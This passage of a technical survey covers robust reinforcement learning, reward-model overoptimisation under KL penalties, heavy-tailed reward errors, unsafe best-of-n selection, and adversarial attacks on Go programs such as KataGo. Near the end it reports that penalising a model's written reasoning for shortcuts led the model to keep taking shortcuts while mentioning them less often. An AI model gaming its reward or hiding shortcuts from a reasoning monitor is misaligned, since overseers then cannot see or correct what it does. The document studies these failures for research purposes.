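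*Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) studies learning from a fixed dataset when the dynamics are linear in d known features, using total-variation uncertainty sets. Its pessimistic algorithm improves on earlier bounds by at least a factor of d under weak coverage assumptions.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study learning from live interaction and allow general classes of functions, including neural networks. Their bound uses the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension instead of the number of states. This is roughly the number of times the learner can meet a new situation in which an estimate that fits all the past data is still badly wrong. They assume that no environment in the set allows a transition that is impossible in training. The coin-flip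 example satisfies that assumption, so the doubt about the earlier chi-squared bound also applies to the efficient rates they report for small state spaces.

Another common requirement is completeness, which means that applying the robust Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same condition for several interacting learners. A table of values satisfies completeness automatically, but nobody has a practical way to check it for a large neural network.

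### Rewards learned from preferences

When the reward is learned from comparisons, the uncertainty is mainly about the comparison data rather than the dynamics. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) places an uncertainty set around the distribution of comparisons. In each batch, the algorithm gives more weight to the comparisons that the reward model predicts worst, within a limit on how far the weights can move, and then updates the model. It applies the same idea when training the policy.

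*Direct preference optimisation* skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a robust version comes close to the best robust policy parameters with a finite number of comparisons. Earlier work had shown only that the optimisation converges, not how many comparisons are enough. The proof relies on strong convexity, which the training losses of neural networks generally lack. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) aims for the same kind of robustness with few samples, using a simpler method based on regression.

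These guarantees cover changes in prompts or annotators better than the shift caused by optimisation. In the rare-error example at β = 10, a KL set around the original outputs would need a radius of 6.4 to include the optimised policy's outputs. This is close to 6.9, the radius at which an adversary could put all its weight on outputs that occur once in a thousand. Reweighting also cannot correct the score for a kind of output that no annotator has compared.

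## Does a KL penalty prevent overoptimisation?

Language model training usually relies on a KL penalty to keep the policy near outputs on which the learned reward is fairly accurate. The penalty guards against errors in the reward, not in the dynamics. It has one adjustable weight, 1/β, and takes little compute. How well it works depends on the learned reward's errors on rare outputs, and KL divergence is a poor measure of how much more common those outputs become.

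### The 2022 experiment

Overoptimisation is expensive to measure because someone has to judge the policy's outputs throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

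They used best-of-n sampling and PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence from the reference policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score's gain:

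best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. In reinforcement learning, the size of the proxy reward model hardly affected a, but b fell as the model grew, so a larger model mainly delayed the decline.

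Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but left the gold score about the same. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. This makes sense because optimising the penalised objective means finding the highest proxy score at each KL divergence, without any information about the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

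Reinforcement learning also required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score.

The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, because the gold model's scores were the true reward by definition. Human annotators can prefer responses that only appear to be what they want.

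### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to find out how much KL divergence a given amount of data can justify. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL limit, and p the fraction of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. Then no method can improve the average true reward by more than

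σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part comes from the inequality gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, which holds for every t > 0. Minimising over t gives σ√(2K). The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K exceeds ln(2M), further optimisation cannot raise the limit. Doubling the data therefore raises this threshold by only about 0.7 nats. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by just 37%.

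The measured peaks fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0% and was not distinguishable from √(log M) in the tests for that proxy, but √(log M) did better in the tests for the two larger proxies. Exact exponential reweighting gave the same pattern as best-of-n.

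The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. In their proof, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average of this score under any policy equals the average true reward, so optimising it never does harm. Real proxies, however, have errors that optimisation can exploit.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use KL divergence to decide how much to distrust the learned reward, instead of penalising the divergence directly. They place an uncertainty set around the reward, enlarge the set as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and minimise worst-case regret over it. On their benchmark, their method's gold score peaked at 1.43, against 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO,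 a related algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt.

A strong KL penalty can also reduce accuracy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, ordinary training made exploits of the checker rarer, and strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings the exploits took over completely, and staying near the reference policy would have been better.

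Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights the original policy by an exponential function of the reward. If a checker gives a correct answer and an exploit the same reward, the optimal policy therefore keeps them in their original proportion. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the two start out equally likely and the exploit scores higher, the optimal policy favours the exploit at any finite penalty weight.

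### A regret bound for KL-regularised training

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that shows what the penalty's protection depends on. They score each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. Regret is the gap in this score between the policy trained on the learned reward and the policy that the same penalty would have produced from the true reward. Then

regret ≤ (β/2) × (largest coverage ratio) × (variance of the reward error on the data)

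A heavier penalty means a smaller β, which lowers the bound. The bound uses the largest coverage ratio across all outputs and all policies that training could produce from a weighted average of the learned and true rewards. It uses the variance of the error because adding a constant to every score does not change which policy training favours.

The factor of one half comes from changing the learned reward gradually into the true one. The regret equals 1/β times the KL divergence between the two optimised policies. That divergence is at most β²/2 times the largest variance of the reward error under any policy optimised for a reward along this path. The coverage ratio converts that variance into a variance on the data.

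In the rare-error example, the error's variance under the reference policy is 0.004. At β = 1, the largest coverage ratio is 2.7, which gives a regret bound of 0.0054. The actual regret is 0.0031. At β = 10, the ratio is 957 and the bound is 19, while the actual regret is 1.6. The bound is useless at β = 10 because no policy in the example can have a regret above 1.7.

The bound does not include the KL divergence, which can stay moderate while the coverage ratio becomes very large. At β = 10, the KL divergence is only about 6.4 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 914.

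The next table shows how common a rare kind of output can become within a limit of 1 on each divergence:

| Probability under the reference policy | Highest probability with KL ≤ 1 | Highest probability with chi-squared ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 3.3% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 0.0001% |

Making an output a billion times rarer reduces what the KL limit allows by only a factor of five, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. The same numerical limit does not represent the same amount of optimisation under the two measures, but this does not affect the trend down each column.

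The problem also occurs outside language models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies a robot planner that samples action sequences and weights them exponentially by a learned preference reward. This planner is KL-regularised by construction, but it can still exploit errors in the reward.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Suppose an output has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy, and the learned reward overrates it by a million. Moving 0.1% of the policy's probability to this output raises the average learned reward by 1,000. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then about 0.02 nats, because moving a small probability α to an output with original probability q produces a divergence of roughly α · log(α/q).

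The chi-squared divergence is α²/q, or about a million, and its square root is about 1,000. The root mean squared reward error under the reference policy is 1, so a penalty equal to this error times √χ² would cancel the whole gain.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives most of its probability to the overrated output unless the penalty's weight exceeds about 36,000. Training might still not find this policy, because a billion responses sampled from the reference policy have only a 0.1% chance of including that output. The risk is greater if the network generalises towards it from similar outputs in the sample.

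Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. Heavy-tailed here means that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof builds such a policy:

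1. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t.
2. These outputs each score more than t, so the average learned reward rises by about c or more.
3. The KL cost is about (c/t) · log(1/Pr(score > t)).
4. For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t rises. If the tail instead fell as exp(−t), the cost would stay near c.

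If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy hardly affects the average true reward. Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward can therefore produce a policy that has a very high learned reward but is no better than the reference policy.

Light-tailed errors allow a guarantee. An inequality that Wang, Liu and Blanchet use says that, for every λ > 0,

average error under the policy ≤ (1/λ) · [ KL + log(average of exp(λ · error) under the reference policy) ]

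If errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the best λ gives a limit of s · √(2 · KL), so at a KL of 2 nats the policy is overrated by at most 2s on average. For heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(λ · error) is infinite for every λ, so the inequality gives no limit.

A limit on overrating does not guarantee that the true reward rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded. The exponential weight is the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error. When the two are independent, the error's factor does not affect which true rewards the policy favours, so the average true reward is the same as if the policy had been trained on the true reward itself.

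If the error depends on the true reward, optimisation can fail to raise the true reward even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 if the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

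### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. The larger model's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous, but the chat model's responses are more relevant to training than random tokens.

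Sampling gives little information about events as rare as one in a trillion, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the trillion-to-one output, by contrast, a tiny KL divergence was enough to produce a huge reward.

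The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out heavy tails. The tests also measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, because outputs that exploit a reward model also tend to be worse. They note that the earlier reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

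### Best-of-n selection behind a safety filter

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) later compared the upper tails of the learned reward for safe and unsafe responses. They studied a common method in which a program samples N responses, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest learned reward. The filter wrongly accepts a few unsafe responses. If these dominate the highest rewards, a large N makes an unsafe choice almost certain.

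Overoptimisation can occur even when neither tail is heavy in the technical sense. In one of their simulations, 2.5% of accepted responses are unsafe, and reward errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0 for unsafe responses and 0.2 for safe ones. Selecting the highest-scoring of 8,192 samples returns an unsafe response 99.96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20. The KL divergence from the filtered distribution is at most about 8 nats.

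A limit on chi-squared divergence gives a guarantee that does not depend on N. If a share κ of accepted responses is unsafe, Wachi and colleagues prove that any policy restricted to accepted responses satisfies

unsafe share ≤ κ + √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ))

where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the filtered distribution. With κ = 0.025 and χ² = 1, the limit is 18%. A chi-squared limit cannot remove the unsafe responses that the filter accepted, and it still allows the policy to favour them.

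Wachi and colleagues also sampled from a language model with 7 billion parameters, generating 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. A separate classifier judged which responses were unsafe. With one reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, it fell to 6.8% on the same responses, with the same filter and safety labels. In both cases, only 1.6% of choices were unsafe because no safe response was available. The results differed because the first reward model more often scored an unsafe response above every safe one.

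With the second reward model, a chi-squared-regularised selection rule made unsafe choices 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-n.

### When training loses the best responses

The penalty can also fail to protect training when the reward is exactly right. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend, can almost eliminate the best response while the average reward rises. They call this failure coverage collapse.

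REINFORCE changes each response's logit in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its reward and the average. A common response's logit can therefore rise more than that of a rarer response with a higher reward. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 15%, 75% and 10%. The average reward is 0.825. The best response's logit rises in proportion to 0.15 × 0.175 = 0.026, and the second-best's in proportion to 0.75 × 0.075 = 0.056. After normalisation, the best response is less likely than before, even though the average reward has risen.

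In this example the loss is small and soon reverses. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the loss continues until the best response is exponentially rare. The base policy needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response, yet REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε before it stays within ε of the best possible reward. The result holds with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

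A KL penalty to the base policy does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy get within ε of the optimum, and a penalty that weak has a noticeable effect only after the policy has almost stopped producing the best response. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it always samples from the base policy. With an accurate reward, its chance of missing every best response is at most 6/n in this case.

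As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the latest policy. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset. If every stage were solved exactly with a penalty weight of 1, about 180 stages would bring the policy within 0.01 of the optimum in their case. They also prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets need only polynomially many steps in 1/ε.

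Resets are riskier when the reward is learned, because they also remove the penalty for moving away from the original policy. In theory, k stages, each solved exactly, lead to the same policy as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that resets match this prediction on the learned reward but reach a significantly higher true reward than a single stage. The true reward therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum, and theories based on exact reweighting don't account for the path.

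### What a KL limit guarantees

If the true reward is bounded, a small KL divergence guarantees that the policy cannot become much worse. For a true reward between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. This bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 1, the full range of the reward, so it no longer guarantees anything. The inequality also never guarantees an improvement. That would require the gain in learned reward to exceed the possible overrating, which can't be calculated without knowing the tails of the error distribution.

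A KL penalty is weaker than a hard limit on KL divergence, because a high enough learned reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If the learned reward is bounded, with scores spanning a range of R, exact optimisation makes no output more than exp(βR) times as likely as it was before, where β is the inverse of the penalty's weight. When β is large, outputs can still become far more likely.

Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward where the task allows it. But they point out that clipping the reward of a share-trading program would remove the incentive to avoid huge losses.

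## Do trained defences hold against new attacks?

A KL penalty discourages harmless departures from the reference policy as much as harmful ones. Many designers also use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. This usually works against the attacks in the training data, but it is harder to defend against an attacker who studies the finished system and looks for a new weakness.

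An attacker can falsify the policy's observations, for example by altering a camera image. It can also act in the same environment, as an opponent in a game does, or exploit the learned reward. The attacker that exploits the reward is usually the policy being trained, because training favours any output that the reward model scores too highly.

False observations don't change the dynamics or the reward. An unknown opponent makes the dynamics uncertain, because its moves help determine the next state. Only attacks on the learned reward involve uncertainty about the reward.

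### False observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state s, an attacker shows the policy an observation o from a permitted set B(s), such as all camera images that differ from the true one by at most a given amount. The policy acts on o, but the reward and the next state depend on s. The worst-case value of a fixed policy π satisfies

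v(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σ over a of π(a | o) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

Choosing which observations to show the agent is an ordinary planning problem for the attacker, with those observations as its actions. Reinforcement learning can therefore be used to search for a strong attacker, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021).

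The standard model of noisy sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, does not cover this case. It fixes the probability of each observation in each state, but an attacker picks whichever observation most harms the policy in use.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one. A policy that uses only the current observation has to respond the same way in every state where the attacker could show that observation. A policy with memory can rule out some of those states.

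Suppose a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor. At each step it either moves one cell to the right or presses a button, which ends the task. It succeeds only if it presses the button in cell 3, and an attacker can shift its position reading by one cell in either direction. A memoryless policy must press with probability at least q at readings 2, 3 and 4 to guarantee that it presses in cell 3 with probability at least q. But the attacker can also show a reading of 2 in cells 1 and 2, so the robot gets past those cells with probability at most (1 − q)². The guaranteed success rate is therefore at most q(1 − q)², which peaks at 4/27, or about 15%, when q = 1/3. A robot that counts its moves and presses the button after three of them always succeeds.

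The 2020 paper also proposes a defence and reports that it significantly improved robustness to strong white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the policy's weights. The researchers designed two of those attacks. This makes the test more demanding than one that uses only existing attacks, but someone else may still find a stronger attack.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proven lower bound on performance against every attack within a stated limit. Randomised smoothing provides one by adding random noise to each observation before the policy receives it. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the policy completes its task with probability p when nobody interferes. Let ε limit the total size of the attacker's changes over an episode, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The policy then still completes the task with probability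 at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The bound holds because the attacker can only move the centre of the noise distribution, and a small move leaves most of the distribution overlapping with the original. In the worst case, success depends only on how far the noise falls in the attacker's direction. The policy then succeeds when that distance is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p), and the attacker can lower this threshold by ε. The bound applies even if the attacker chooses each change after seeing the earlier steps.

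With p = 0.95, the certified success rate is 87% at ε = σ/2, 74% at ε = σ and 36% at ε = 2σ. These perturbations are small, since an attacker who spreads a total of σ evenly over 200 steps can shift each observation by only 0.07σ. Adding more noise can certify larger perturbations, but it usually makes the task harder and so lowers p.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker finds its changes, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. It does need a meaningful way to measure the size of a change. This is possible for a shifted sensor reading, but a user can rephrase a request to a chatbot so that it shares almost no words with the original and still asks for the same thing. In Go, an opponent may play any legal move, so the attack isn't limited to small changes.

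### An adversary that loses to amateurs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and plays better with more "visits", or search steps per move. Idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so there was some reason to expect KataGo to be robust.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions with more search.

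Wang and colleagues' first adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness.

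The new adversary, which loses to human amateurs, beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

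The weakness extends beyond one copy of KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

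Strong players achieve far less against KataGo without the exploit. An expert using it could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, South Korea's leading player and one of the best in the world, beat KataGo by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). However, he started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

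### New adversaries against three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions in which the ring attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. The original adversary later won none of 50 games against an updated network that used only 32 visits. This result puts a 95% upper limit of about 6% on that adversary's win rate, but it does not limit the win rate of other adversaries. After Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the updated networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

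Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). All but one of the attacks in the table involve capturing a ring.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
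| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring attack, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring attack, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring attack, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
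| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the work by FAR.AI, the research institute that carried it out.

**Hand-made positions.** By 2024, KataGo had trained on many more ring positions, including some that online players had found, but new ring attacks still worked. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, the gift attack, in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit and then cannot retake because a rule forbids repeating a position. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training the network it beat.

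**Repeated adversarial training.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, with 18% of KataGo's games played against the latest adversary. After each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat that adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and the final network could also beat all the earlier adversaries. They then trained a separate adversary with less than 5% of the defended network's compute. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

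The last adversary from the nine rounds, which had more training, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A designer who had tested only the less-trained adversary might have concluded that 4,096 visits were enough. A system's win rate against any one adversary is only an upper bound on the win rate it can guarantee.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks misjudge large groups because they build up their view of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of games to a new adversary, so convolution is probably not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may not explore enough unusual positions.

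To a human player, the successful ring attacks are minor variations that are about equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned to handle the particular rings in their training data without learning to handle rings in general.

### Attacks reported since 2024

In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the program nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark suggests that the weakness survives, but a series of games against a known version of a program would be much stronger evidence.

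*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests self-play against a different kind of attack, in which an adversary removes some of a player's actions. Across five algorithms and seven small environments, including simplified forms of poker, self-play agents were brittle to this attack and did not recover with longer training. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over removing actions at random rose from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. This attacker is more powerful than the one in Go, since real opponents usually cannot remove a player's options.

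Finding attacks may also come to take less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy for several interacting agents fails. Wang and colleagues had to train a neural network for each attack, but MADRID needs no training or gradients. Defenders could use such a method too. In the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so a faster search would let defenders train against many more attacks.

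### Do repaired reward models resist new exploits?

A policy that trains on a reward model has much the same access to it as the Go adversary had to KataGo. The policy can get the reward model's score for any output it produces, without access to its weights, and the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy adapts.

The best test of a repaired reward model is to train a new policy against it for a long time. Showing that the old attack no longer works is weaker evidence, because KataGo beat each adversary it had trained against and then lost to new ones.

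By that test, the repairs in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* and the repeated rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

These experiments used small models or a simulated true reward, so they don't settle how long a repair lasts in a large training run with human judgements.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Designers sometimes lower a policy's reward when a detector flags a shortcut, which is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The policy can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by hiding it from the detector.

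*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. After this, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but of the shortcuts the model took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. If these features track the number of shortcuts, those the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth.

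In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison has only two runs. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The reasoning can help people notice shortcuts, and penalising it teaches the model to stop mentioning them.

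### Does the result for Go carry over?

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else. KataGo plays far better than humans, its opponents can make only a limited set of moves, and winning is an exact measure of success. If a program remains exploitable under those conditions, a chatbot that accepts any text and learns from an imperfect reward seems likely to do worse.

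Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable. The programs share a training method that exposes them to few styles of play, and misjudging one group of stones can decide a game. Training against a varied population of opponents or using the methods that researchers have used for poker and Stratego might work better. Neither paper tested these alternatives on Go.

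In the experiments, the defended program also stays fixed while the attacker trains. A company that runs a chatbot, however, can watch for repeated attempts, block accounts and update the model. A designer can likewise inspect a policy's outputs during training and correct the reward before continuing. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update in response to attacks, but do not test any.

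The Go results show that excellent average performance and success against known attacks are poor evidence of robustness to an attacker who can adapt, though they don't show that every system has an easy-to-find exploit. This applies directly to learned rewards, because the policy adapts throughout training.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Supporters of adversarial training reply that it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't guarantee robustness. It can still stop less skilled attackers, and others may not try if an exploit would take more time or money than it is worth.

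The Go experiments partly support this. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate after KataGo's adversarial training than before. They think it plausible that much more of this training could make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it.

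But attackers may need to train an attack only once. After the ring attack became public, human players used it against several other programs without training a program of their own. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage, because each defence they tried could still be beaten.

The argument that defences help by making attacks take more effort applies differently to learned rewards, because a policy in training keeps searching for exploits, however hard they are to find, until the designer stops training it. A repair that makes exploits harder to find therefore allows more steps of useful training, but the designer benefits only by stopping before those extra steps run out.

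## How much performance does caution cost?

Protection against errors in the reward or the dynamics lowers performance when there turns out to be no error. For example, the early-stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested prevented every fall in true return but gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average. Part of such a loss is necessary for the guarantee. The rest comes from how the designer defines the worst case, and a better definition can reduce it.

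### Why worst-case policies can be poor in ordinary conditions

When the dynamics are uncertain, the uncertainty set may combine errors that would almost never occur together. Suppose a journey has 100 steps. The nominal model gives each step a 1% chance of failure, so the journey succeeds 37% of the time, but the true chance of failure at any one step could be 2%. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose 2% at every step, which lowers the guaranteed success rate to 13%. If at most 13 steps can deviate, as with the budget that Mannor and colleagues proposed, the guarantee is 32%.

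Grand-Clément describes a broader class, k-rectangular sets, for problems that visit each state at most once. Learning the transition probabilities in some states may narrow the possibilities in the others. In a k-rectangular set, at most k different sets of possibilities can remain for any group of states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning the probabilities in one state doesn't narrow those in another. A budget of 13 deviations has k = 14, because anywhere from 0 to 13 deviations may be left. The designer can add the remaining possibilities to the state and solve the problem step by step. But the policy must then observe the transition probabilities themselves after each step, and in a real system it can usually observe only the next state.

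An uncertainty set can also be too large because it puts no useful limit on how bad unfamiliar behaviour could be. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that a standard form of pessimism for fixed datasets amounts to giving every state-action pair outside the data the lowest possible reward. If rewards range from −1 to 1, an untried action is treated as earning −1 even if all similar actions in the data earned 0.5.

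Some worst-case objectives, such as those using the very large KL sets that Wang, Bastian and colleagues analysed, discard much of what the designer has estimated. Suppose one action fails once in 100 tries, another fails half the time, and they are otherwise identical. At a radius of 4.7, the robust objective rates the two actions equally.

A natural compromise is an objective between the average and the worst case, such as a low percentile of the return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown dynamics as random and compares such objectives. In one of its examples, a system earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, the average return is 2.56, the tenth percentile is 1.10 and the worst case is 1.

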